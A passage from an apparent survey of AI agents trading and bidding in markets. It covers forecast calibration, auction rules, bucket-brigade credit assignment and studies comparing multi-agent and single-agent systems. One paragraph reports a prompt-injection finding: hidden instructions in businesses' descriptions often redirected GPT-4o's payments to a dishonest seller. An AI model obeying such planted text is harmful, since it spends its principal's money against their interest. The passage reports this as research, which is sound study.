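| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

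The models were almost equally good at the tasks, but their stated chances of success differed by more than 30 percentage points. An auction that relied on these numbers would mostly select for confidence. The token forecasts were worse. Every model used more tokens than it forecast, and Gemini used 31 times its forecast.

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance, and likewise for other percentages. The Claude models came close on average, but forecasts used in an auction also need to distinguish the tasks an agent will complete from those it will fail. An agent that gives 80% for every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish between tasks at all. Fradkin and Krishnan therefore compared the squared error of each model's forecasts with the error from always forecasting the average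 success rate. Only the Claude models had a lower error than this constant forecast, Opus by 6% and Sonnet by 2%.

Underconfidence disappears on harder tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which had been slightly underconfident in the MarketBench test, succeeded on 27%, but even when reviewing its finished work, it put the average chance that the work was correct at 61%.

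These results fit together if a model's confidence falls more slowly than its success rate as tasks get harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared two sets of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and found that every model's forecast was lower on the harder set but fell by less than its success rate. The gap between forecast and success rate was smallest for GLM-5.2, at 13 to 15 percentage points, and largest for the small model Qwen3.5-9B, at 38 to 41 points. If that holds generally, the cheap agents, whose overconfidence does the most damage in a market, are also the most overconfident.

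Agents also have to bid before they start a task, when their forecasts can be unreliable. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models predicted, before starting, how much of a task they would complete in a physical or simulated environment. All eight models' predictions were less accurate than the estimates they made after finishing. Kaddour and colleagues found that models were no better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than before starting, but their early forecasts were still little better than chance. GPT-5.2 Codex's early forecast was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

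*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models from three families on 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models were overconfident. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

### How overconfidence wins auctions

Suppose a contract pays an agent b if it succeeds and charges it a penalty F if it fails. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected profit is pb − (1 − p)F − c. Setting this to zero gives the lowest price at which the agent should accept the task:

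break-even bid = (c + (1 − p)F)/p

An agent with a higher estimate of p, its chance of success, bids lower because it expects to collect the payment more often and pay the penalty less often. Suppose the penalty is $2 and two agents each spend 10 cents per attempt. One correctly estimates its chance of success at 80% and bids 62.5 cents. The other believes its chance is 90% when it is actually 60%, so it bids 33 cents instead of the $1.50 it should bid.

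The less able agent wins. Under the second-price rule, it receives 62.5 cents when it succeeds, and it expects to make about 26 cents per task. Its actual average result is 0.6 × 62.5 − 0.4 × 200 − 10, a loss of about 53 cents. Bidding honestly doesn't protect the agent, because its bid is the price at which it believes it would break even. The principal is also worse off, because the task fails 40% of the time instead of 20%.

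Fradkin and Krishnan used this formula, with a $2 penalty, to turn each model's forecasts into bids. In their simulation, each model bid alone against a hidden maximum price that the software picked at random between $0 and $1. If the bid was below that price, the model won the task and was paid the hidden price, so it had the same reason to bid honestly as in a second-price auction.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won only 5.4%. Either model would have earned about 39 cents per task if it had known exactly which tasks it could do. According to the paper, Gemini earned 30 cents and GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents. On tasks this easy, underconfidence can cost a model more than overconfidence, because an underconfident model bids too high and misses work it could have done.

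Gemini's profit of 30 cents is probably too high, because it seems to leave out the penalties. If Gemini won the tasks it failed as often as it won the others, penalties would have cost it about 33 cents per task. Its successes could have earned at most 40 cents, so its true profit would have been under 8 cents.

### Correcting the forecasts

The simplest fix is to tell the agent about its past performance. Fradkin and Krishnan added a short history to each prompt, listing the model's success rate on the other tasks, its average stated confidence, and how much it usually underestimated its token use. If a software project had enough tasks, the prompt also included the model's record on that project.

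The average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. Yet the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than a constant forecast, and average profit in the simulated auctions barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. The history mainly corrected the models' overall confidence and did little to help them recognise which tasks they would fail.

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live test in which all six models bid on 50 of the tasks. The software gave each task to the bidder with the highest score:

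score = p × (value − asking price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

If the first attempt failed, a different model could make a second. The first four rows below come from this test and its variations, and the last comes from a run in which GPT-5.2 did every task alone.

| Who chose the agent | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Bidding, original run | 29 |
| Bidding, repeat run | 23 |
| Bidding, with each model's history in its prompt | 28 |
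| GPT-5.2-pro, acting as a central router | 27 |
| Nobody: GPT-5.2 did every task | 24 |

The two runs with identical bidding rules differed by six tasks, so none of the gaps in the table is reliable. Fradkin and Krishnan blame the worse result mainly on Gemini, whose aggressive bids crowded out better-suited models. They also suspect that the original run beat GPT-5.2 alone because it could draw on several models, not because of the bidding. The agents' tools mattered more than the bidding or the mix of models. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same 50 tasks when it had a command line and could run tests as it worked.

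Another repair leaves the agent's forecast alone and has the auctioneer correct it. In Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, a planner splits a question into parts, and two models state their confidence on each part. A program that has learned from earlier questions with known answers converts each statement into a more realistic probability p. It uses different corrections for different kinds of task. The part then goes to the model with the highest value of

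p^γ − β × cost

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes small differences between high probabilities count for less, and β sets how much cost matters. The models receive no payments, so this is an auction only in a loose sense.

The correction greatly improved the forecasts. For Grok 4.1, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 22 percentage points to 2. The results below are percentages of correct answers on five tests, compared with those of the stronger single model.

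| Test | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

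The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five tests when agents bid their raw confidence, but better on all five once the bids were corrected.

Only part of that gain comes from the auction. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the questions into parts had already raised the single model's score to 70.0. A further 1.2 points came from updating the correction during the test with the right answers, which a real user would rarely have. AIME has only 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. The smallest gain was on SciCode, where the program had learned from competition problems instead of scientific code. The largest was on SPIQA, where Grok was better at finding the relevant material and Qwen was better at difficult reasoning about it.

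Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical adjustment nearly eliminated GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error. The adjustment can't add information that the original forecasts lack, however, and it leaves the tasks ranked in the same order, from safest to riskiest. Adjusting each agent separately is still worthwhile in an auction because it prevents the most overconfident agent from winning every task.

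Both repairs need records of earlier work with known results, and whoever keeps those records already has much of the information the bids were supposed to reveal. Fradkin and Krishnan accept this and expect future systems to combine markets with central records. They suggest giving each agent a quality score, based partly on the accuracy of its past forecasts, and choosing the winner by price and quality score together. Online advertising auctions already work in a similar way.

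### Agents as buyers and sellers

Agents may also trade with one another on behalf of different principals. In a double auction, buyers and sellers name their prices at the same time. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave three buyers and three sellers one chance each to trade a single item. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next-highest with the next-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

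Agents always knew their own value or cost. In one version of the experiment, they also knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact value or cost. Each of ten models played 30 such markets against copies of itself.

Disclosing the exact figures made most results worse. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the maximum total gain with only the rankings and 64.1% with the exact figures. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 93.6% to 92.0%. The agents' prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, but many of these pairs failed to trade. With exact figures, sellers sought higher markups over their costs under every model, and buyers offered less under every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

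For example, suppose an item costs a seller $40 and is worth $80 to a buyer. If the seller asks $50 and the buyer offers $70, they trade at $60 and each gains $20. If each knows the other's figure and tries to take most of the $40 gain, the seller might ask $75 and the buyer might offer $45, so they don't trade and the $40 gain is lost.

The midpoint rule encourages such behaviour because, as in a first-price auction, an agent's own bid affects the price it gets. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) cites Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that, in general, no rule for trade between a buyer and a seller can guarantee honest bidding, voluntary participation, every worthwhile trade and a balanced budget together. Some double auctions achieve honest bidding by giving up one possible trade.

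More information helped when good trades were hard to find. In a separate experiment, two agents exchanged several kinds of goods. With ten kinds, knowing the other side's exact values raised the total gain for nine of the ten models. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. In another arrangement, a mediator that aimed for the largest total gain received the exact values, and the result was close to the best possible. Erdogan and colleagues chose their markets to bring out particular effects, so the size of the losses may not carry over to ordinary trade. But their results support giving private figures to the auctioneer and keeping them from competitors, as a sealed bid does.

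Buyers can also choose badly when they look for a supplier themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. A customer's agent searched for a restaurant or contractor, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid for one. The strongest models came close to the ideal result when the software gave them the three best matches, but agents did worse when they had to search for themselves.

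Longer lists of search results made the choices even worse. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to low reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

The agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold. In such a market, a business gains more from a fast reply than from a better offer. The same danger exists in Smith's contract net, where a manager may award a task before the deadline. An auction avoids this danger by opening all the bids together.

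Some models were also easy to deceive. Businesses in the simulation could claim false awards or hide instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. These models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may choose more carefully.

The most realistic test, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), used real belongings. Sixty-nine employees each received $100 and told a Claude agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained for a week in December 2025 without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

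Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

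The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one version and Opus in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Principals may therefore need to compare prices across many deals to discover that their agent is bargaining badly.

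## Chains of sales: how payments pass credit back through a task

The auctions described so far pay an agent for a result that someone can check, such as a working bug fix. In a longer task, there may be nothing to check until the end. Suppose one agent finds documents, a second extracts figures from them, and a third writes a report that the principal buys for $10. Most of the value may come from the search, but only the writer produces something the principal wants. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step or agent contributed to a result.

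One way to measure an agent's contribution is to repeat the task without that agent. If any of the three agents is missing, there is no report, so each seems to have contributed the full $10, and the three contributions add up to $30. The reruns also cost money. Alternatively, the agents can sell the unfinished work to one another. An agent's contribution is then the price at which it sold the work minus the price at which it bought it.

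### Holland's bucket brigade

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) set out a payment rule of this kind. At every step, agents bid for the right to continue the task. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, does its part, and then receives the next winner's bid. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward. Suppose the three agents bid $2, $5 and $8 in turn.

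| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the documents | $2 | $5 from the second agent | $3 |
| Extracts the figures | $5 | $8 from the third agent | $3 |
| Writes the report | $8 | $10 from the principal | $2 |

The first agent's $2 goes to whoever supplied the task. If bₜ is the winning bid at step t, and rₜ is any reward that comes from outside at that step, then

profit at step t = rₜ + bₜ₊₁ − bₜ

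If we add up all the profits, every bid except the first cancels out, because one agent's payment is another's income. The total is 10 − 2 = $8, so the agents share the reward without counting any of it twice.

An agent that leaves the task in a worse state loses money. If the second agent pays $5 but makes so many mistakes that the writer offers only $3, the second agent loses $2. If nobody buys the work, it loses all $5. Nobody has to trace the mistake back to the agent that made it. An agent that keeps making mistakes eventually can't afford to outbid its rivals.

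Holland's agents were simple rules, each with a condition and an action. A rule's money, which Holland called its strength, was also the record of its success. Each rule bid a fixed fraction k of its strength, for example an eighth, so after each win

new strength = old strength − k × old strength + income

A rule that earns $10 every time it acts will gain strength until its strength reaches $80. It then bids $10 and earns $10, so its bid is now an estimate of what acting is worth. The chain with profits of $3, $3 and $2 is therefore still learning.

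Holland had rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction of their strength, so an exception to a general rule tends to outbid it in the cases the exception covers. This also helps the general rule, which no longer pays a bid in cases where it would have failed.

The bucket brigade needs no record of which rule did what, but it learns slowly. The first time a new chain of rules succeeds, only the last rule gains. That rule then bids more, so the rule before it gains the next time, and a rule n steps from the end gains only after about n repetitions. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as a plan to go home. This rule shares in the reward on arrival, and the next time the plan starts, it passes some of that gain directly to the rule that started the plan.

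Holland also considered whether a rule could collect payments without doing useful work. Such a rule sends the message that normally triggers a profitable rule but skips the preparation that the profitable rule needs. The profitable rule then often can't act, so the rule that sent the message pays its bid and receives nothing. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payment scheme for agents that run on language models.

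### Baum's Hayek machine

In practice, Holland's systems did not learn to link rules into long chains that solved interesting problems. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) described a learning system named Hayek, after the economist. The system learns a price for each agent that estimates the future reward from using it, and the agent with the highest estimate acts next. A new agent can enter only if it is likely to do better than its direct competitors.

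*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes the later design, which treats the whole task as a single piece of property. At each step, every agent estimates how valuable the task would be after its own actions, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The winner pays the previous owner and becomes the only agent that can change the task, collect rewards from it or sell it. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) suggests charging the owner a small rent so that it doesn't hold on to the task forever.

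The population also evolves. An agent with enough money creates a slightly altered copy of itself, gives it some starting capital and usually takes a tenth of the copy's profits. Agents leave when their wealth falls below their starting capital.

Baum and Durdanovic hold that such an economy needs three rules. Everything of value must belong to some agent, trade must be voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another must receive. Under these rules, the agents' profits add up to the money that comes in from outside. If the existing agents accept only deals that benefit them, a newcomer can profit only by increasing that total, rather than at their expense.

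Holland's systems broke the ownership rule, because all the rules active at the moment of success shared the reward. Suppose two rules are active when a reward of $12 arrives, and each gets $6. If a third rule pays $1 to be active too, and its action spoils some of the work and cuts the reward to $9, each rule gets $3. The third rule makes a $2 profit even though it reduced the total reward by $3. In the Hayek machine, it would have had to buy the task from agents that could earn $12 with it, and would have earned only $9.

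Baum and Durdanovic also ran versions in which money was not conserved. Whenever agents could create money without solving the problem, they learned to do that instead. When money leaked out of the economy too quickly, the surviving agents were little better than random programs.

Their main test was Blocks World, in which a program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks. Starting from random programs, the economy learned to solve almost all problems with stacks of 200 blocks. The other learning methods they tried solved problems with at most eight blocks. In a control run, the software chose each winner at random, with better odds for higher bidders, so an owner could lose the task to a lower bid. That version never solved a problem with more than six blocks. The economy also learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube.

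These results support the argument about ownership but don't prove that such an economy will find the best way to do a task. The argument assumes that agents recognise a good deal, yet they have to learn what the task is worth while other agents' bids are changing.

### A proof for second-price sales

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that the best overall plan can be a Nash equilibrium of a chain of sales, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

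The proof starts from the value of letting a particular agent act now, if the best agents act at every later step. This value, Q, satisfies

Q(now, agent) = reward now + γ × highest Q at the next step

where γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If every agent bids its own Q, the highest bidder is always the right agent to act, so the designer only has to give agents a reason to bid that amount.

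Chang and colleagues use a second-price auction at each step. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and when it sells the result, it receives the highest bid at the next step. Each agent considers only its profit from one purchase and one resale. As in any second-price auction, each agent does best to bid what the task is worth to it.

At the last step, an agent can't resell the task, so its honest bid is the reward it expects, which is also its Q. One step earlier, an agent can resell the task for the highest of those bids, so its honest bid is the reward it expects from its own step plus γ times that price. This is again its Q, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. If the number of steps is limited, honest bidding by every agent is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing every strategy that never does better than some other strategy and sometimes does worse.

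For example, suppose one agent can turn a set of figures into a table at a cost of $1, and another can turn them into a written summary at no cost. Two chart-makers could earn $10 and $7 from the table, and two writers could each earn $8 from the summary. Ignoring the discount, the best plan is to make the table, which yields $9 after costs. The table-maker doesn't need to know what the chart is for, only that it can expect to resell the table for $10. It therefore bids $9, which beats the summariser's bid of $8.

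The payments don't balance, however, because the better chart-maker pays $7, the second-highest bid, while the table-maker receives $10. Somebody has to add the other $3. The chart-maker could bid $100 and still pay $7. The table-maker would then value the figures at $99, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble.

Giving the seller only the $7 that the buyer pays would make the payments balance, but it could lead to a worse plan. The figures would then be worth $6 to the table-maker but still $8 to the summariser, because the writers' bids for the summary are equal. The summariser would win the figures, and the resulting plan would be worth a dollar less than the best one.

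Identical copies solve both problems. If the better chart-maker has an exact copy, both bid $10, so the buyer pays the seller $10. Chang and colleagues therefore require at least two copies of every agent.

Copies can also help agents avoid bad equilibria while they learn. Suppose a task is worth $1 to one agent and $2 to another, but the first bids $100 and the second bids $0. The first wins and pays the second's bid, which is $0. The second would have to pay $100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid. In most of the experiments, two copies shared one bidding network. An agent that bid $100 would then face a copy with a similar bid, and would have to pay about $100 for a task worth $1 to it.

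The theorem shows that the best plan is an equilibrium, but not that learning agents will reach it. Chang and colleagues tested whether they would, using small neural networks. In one test, a task had six positions in a row, with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. One kind of agent moved the task right and the other moved it left. The copies' bids were partly random and seldom exactly equal, so the amount the seller received still mattered.

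When sellers received the highest bid and buyers paid the second-highest, the agents that moved left outbid those that moved right, even with copies. This fits Baum's warning about creating money. If the top two bids are 0.8 and 0.7, each sale creates 0.1 in new money, and agents can profit by undoing one another's moves. When sellers also received the second-highest bid, agents with copies learned fastest and bid closest to the true values. Without copies, bids under this rule fell almost to zero.

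### Why copies and sole buyers both cause trouble

In October 2026, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues applied these chains to language-model agents in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*. They argue that no owner of an agent would accept the requirement for copies. If two identical agents bid what a task is worth to them, the winner pays exactly that amount and makes no profit. Its owner risks money on every run for no expected gain, and would do just as well to stay out. Owners also have no reason to copy their own agents, and good reason to stop competitors from copying them.

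A market with no competition fails too. If only one agent can use a half-finished task, that agent can buy it for almost nothing, and the seller can't recover its costs.

The three auction rules fail in different ways. In the table below, a half-finished task is worth $8 to one agent and $6 to another. The table assumes that both bid these amounts, though in a first-price auction they would bid somewhat less.

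| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Who covers the shortfall | If the $8 agent is the sole buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, as in the bucket brigade | $8 | $8 | no shortfall | its bid falls toward zero, and so does the seller's income |
| Second-price | $6 | $8 | the platform pays $2 | it pays nothing, and the platform pays $8 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | $6 | $6 | no shortfall, but the seller gets $2 less than the highest bid | it pays nothing, and the seller receives nothing |

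Gemp and colleagues demonstrated the collapse in a simulated translation market. Each agent could translate from one language to another at a cost, and a finished job earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost 50 cents, while going through Spanish cost 2 cents. There was only one agent for each pair of languages, so some agents had no competition.

Under the second-price rule, this market worked only because the platform paid subsidies, including 88 cents for one sale of the Spanish text. Under the other two rules, the agents that produced the Spanish text received almost nothing and went bankrupt. This left other agents as the only buyers at earlier steps, and those agents' bids fell to zero as well. The failure spread to earlier and earlier steps until no route was left.

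The market recovered when several agents with slightly different costs competed for each step. Agents found the cheapest route from French to Korean, through Spanish and English, for 4 cents. Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their later experiments because it needs no subsidy and passes the whole winning bid to the seller.

### Bid shading and what it costs

Bid shading means bidding less than a task is worth, as agents must under the first-price rule to make a profit. An agent first estimates its value v, which is the price it expects on resale minus its own costs, and then bids

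bid = ξ × v

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1. If it wins, its expected profit is (1 − ξ)v. With a value of $8, a ξ of 0.75 gives a bid of $6 and an expected profit of $2. Lowering ξ increases the profit from a win but makes a win less likely. It can also let a less suitable agent win.

Mathematicians have set limits on how much harm this does in a single sale. An earlier theorem guarantees that, at equilibrium, the winners' average value is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the average value of the best bidders. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, proved a better guarantee for markets with close competition. If at least two bidders always value the task at a fraction α or more of the expected top value, the guaranteed share is

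(1 − 1/e) + α/e

When α is one half, the guarantee is about 82%. The guarantee is weaker if competition sometimes fails, but it improves with more competitors. If bidders reach 90% of the expected top value at least nine times in ten, the guarantee is 63% with two bidders, 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

These guarantees don't extend to a chain, where each agent's value depends on the bids of later agents, which bid less than the task is worth to them. Suppose ten agents each do one step, the last earns $10, and each bids 90% of the task's value to it. The tenth agent bids $9, so the task is worth at most $9 to the ninth, which bids at most $8.10. Even if steps two to ten cost nothing, the first agent can resell its work for only $3.87. If its own step costs $4, it won't bid, and the job never starts, even though it would have yielded $6 after costs.

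Closer competition makes agents shade their bids less, which should reduce this loss. Gemp and colleagues don't prove how much competition a chain needs, so the case for imperfect competition rests on their experiments.

### Four ways to learn a bid

In those experiments, the language models that did the work never changed. Each agent had a separate small network that learned how much the task was worth to it and how far below that value to bid. The only feedback each agent received was whether it had won and, if so, how much it earned. Gemp and colleagues compared four ways to learn ξ.

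Mirror descent lowers ξ after each win and raises it after each loss:

new ξ = ξ × e^(−η) after a win, or ξ × e^η after a loss

The step size η is larger when the agent is less certain of the task's value. With η at 0.1, a ξ of 0.80 drops to about 0.72 after a win and rises to about 0.88 after a loss. The agent's network then learns to output the new ξ.

An agent using Thompson sampling keeps a range of guesses about the lowest winning ξ, picks one at random and bids accordingly. Even if the guesses centre on the right number, half of the bids are too low. When the agent's only rival is less suitable, losing those bids can break the chain of sales.

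The Bayes-optimal method uses the same kind of guesses but picks the ξ with the highest expected profit, which is the profit margin times the chance of winning. This often leads to a low bid. If the bid loses, it only confirms that low bids lose, so the agent becomes more certain of its guesses without trying a higher bid.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used general method of learning from rewards, makes a choice more likely if its profit beats the agent's recent average. This causes trouble under competition because margins shrink as rivals improve. An agent that wins by raising its bid may earn less than it used to, so PPO lowers the bid again, even though the higher bid won.

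In the translation market with two competitors for each step, mirror descent and PPO kept the chain working, but the other two methods did poorly. With four competitors, all four methods succeeded.

### Results on news and mathematics

The news task tested whether agents could find and combine scattered facts. Gemp and colleagues generated 1,000 fictional controversies, so that no model could answer from memory, and divided the documents among an encyclopedia, technical journals, news media and social media. Two agents competed to search each collection, one with narrow queries and the other with broader ones. Another agent wrote the final answer and collected the reward. They compared this system with a single agent that could search all four collections within the same limit of eight steps.

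| Method | Success rate | Cost per task in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| Single agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 |
| Market with mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Market with PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 |

All the agents in the market ran on Flash-Lite, the smaller model. When they bid using mirror descent, they came within six percentage points of the larger model at about a tenth of its cost, and the active agents made a profit. When they bid using PPO, they did worse than one Flash-Lite agent working alone, so the bidding method mattered more than the market itself.

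The market was also only partly decentralised, because a central language model scored every agent before each sale from 0 to 10 for how useful it would be next, and the agents based their bids on these scores. The model was instructed to give the answer-writing agent a 0 or 1 while important facts were missing. It therefore did much of what a lead agent would do, and it accounted for almost half of the market's cost. Unlike the single agents, the bidders had also learned from many earlier tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from prices.

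The mathematics task tested whether a market of agents could decide when to stop working. It used Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Three agents competed to propose a solution, three to check it and three to improve it. A tenth agent bid to submit the current answer, and the work ended when its bid was the highest. All the agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the bidders learned by PPO on problems outside the test.

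| Method | Accuracy | Average number of improvements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always improve once | 70.5% | 1 |
| Always improve twice | 71.8% | 2 |
| A language model decides whether to continue | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Market | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The market's 2.2-point lead over the language model was small but statistically significant. The market again used a central model to score the candidate solutions, and its bidders had learned from similar problems. The language model that decided whether to continue had only its instructions, so a trained central controller might have done just as well.

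On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, the market had no clear advantage. It answered 85.0% correctly, against 84.8% for a single agent with the same model, and cost about eight times as much. Most of that went to scoring the agents.

Gemp and colleagues did not test agents that bid maliciously or collude. Their market also allows only one agent to work at a time, because whoever buys the task buys all of it. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing a task into separate goods, so that agents can buy only the parts they need and work in parallel. The market would then have to find prices for many goods at once, and these prices are often too hard to compute.

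## When a hierarchy, a market or a single agent does better

Finding prices is one coordination cost, meaning a cost that a population incurs by working together and that a single agent would avoid. Coordination costs include the tokens used for instructions, bids, reports and checks, the time agents spend waiting for one another, and the mistakes caused by incomplete messages. Several agents do better than one only if the gains from dividing the work exceed these costs.

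### What the cost depends on

The cost matters least when a task splits into parts that don't affect each other. Suppose a job would take one agent T minutes, a share s of it splits evenly among n workers, and the lead agent spends c minutes instructing and checking each worker. The job then takes about

(1 − s)T + sT/n + cn

minutes. For a 60-minute job of which 90% splits, with one minute per worker, seven workers finish in about 21 minutes. Thirty workers need about 38, because the lead spends half an hour on them. If only 20% of the job splits, even the best team takes 55 minutes.

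Explaining the work can be just as limiting. If 90% of the job can be split among workers but each one needs ten minutes of the lead's time, the best team has two workers and takes 53 minutes. Anthropic points out that a company may hold long meetings to agree on a direction before anyone starts, but for an agent, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for keeping the context in one place. Let C be everything a single agent has in its context window, M the messages that a team would make out of C, and Y the correct answer. Since M comes entirely from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

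I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A single agent that made full use of C would therefore do at least as well as the team.

Real agents don't always make full use of their context, and some jobs don't fit in one window. How teams compare with a single agent also depends on how much the models can write while reasoning. *PACE* (2026), which pools many earlier comparisons, gives results from the same study at different token limits. With 100 tokens, which cut the single agent off in the middle of its reasoning, teams scored 7.7 percentage points higher. They scored 1.2 points lower with 500 tokens, and 2.3 to 3.5 points lower with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

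The inequality is also of little use when the relevant knowledge starts out in different agents. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

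Agents can pass on knowledge with less effort through a bid than through a discussion, but only if that knowledge can be expressed as a number. An agent can state in a bid what a translation would cost it, but a worker changing an online shop's pages can't learn from a price how the database stores a currency. This suggests using markets for separate tasks when agents differ in skill or cost, and a lead agent when the parts have to fit together.

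### Five arrangements on six sets of tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much difference the arrangement of agents makes. The study, since revised, covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement and one of six benchmarks. The five arrangements were a single agent, a lead with three workers, three peers that discussed the task in rounds, a lead combined with peer discussion, and three separate agents whose answers a program joined. The paper calls the peers "decentralised", but they debated rather than bid, so none of the five arrangements was a market.

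The table gives the single agent's average score and the percentage change from that score under three of the other arrangements.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Lead and workers | Peers in discussion | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
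| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19% | −6% | +2% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

The changes ranged from +80.8% to −70.0% and averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and arrangements. Knowing that a system has several agents therefore barely helps predict whether it will do better.

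The run records show why the extremes differ. A financial question often splits into parts, so one worker could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on the company's operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, since the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

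Coordination took up much of the teams' effort. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, peers in discussion 26.1, a lead with workers 27.7, and the mixture 44.3. Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as equal, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but they were only roughly matched. The single agent could take at most 10 turns, while three workers with three turns in each of five rounds could take 45. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per token as the team with a lead, although their success rates were almost the same, so the team must have used more tokens in total. Because this mismatch favoured the teams, it strengthens the evidence that they did worse on some tasks and weakens the evidence that they did better on others.

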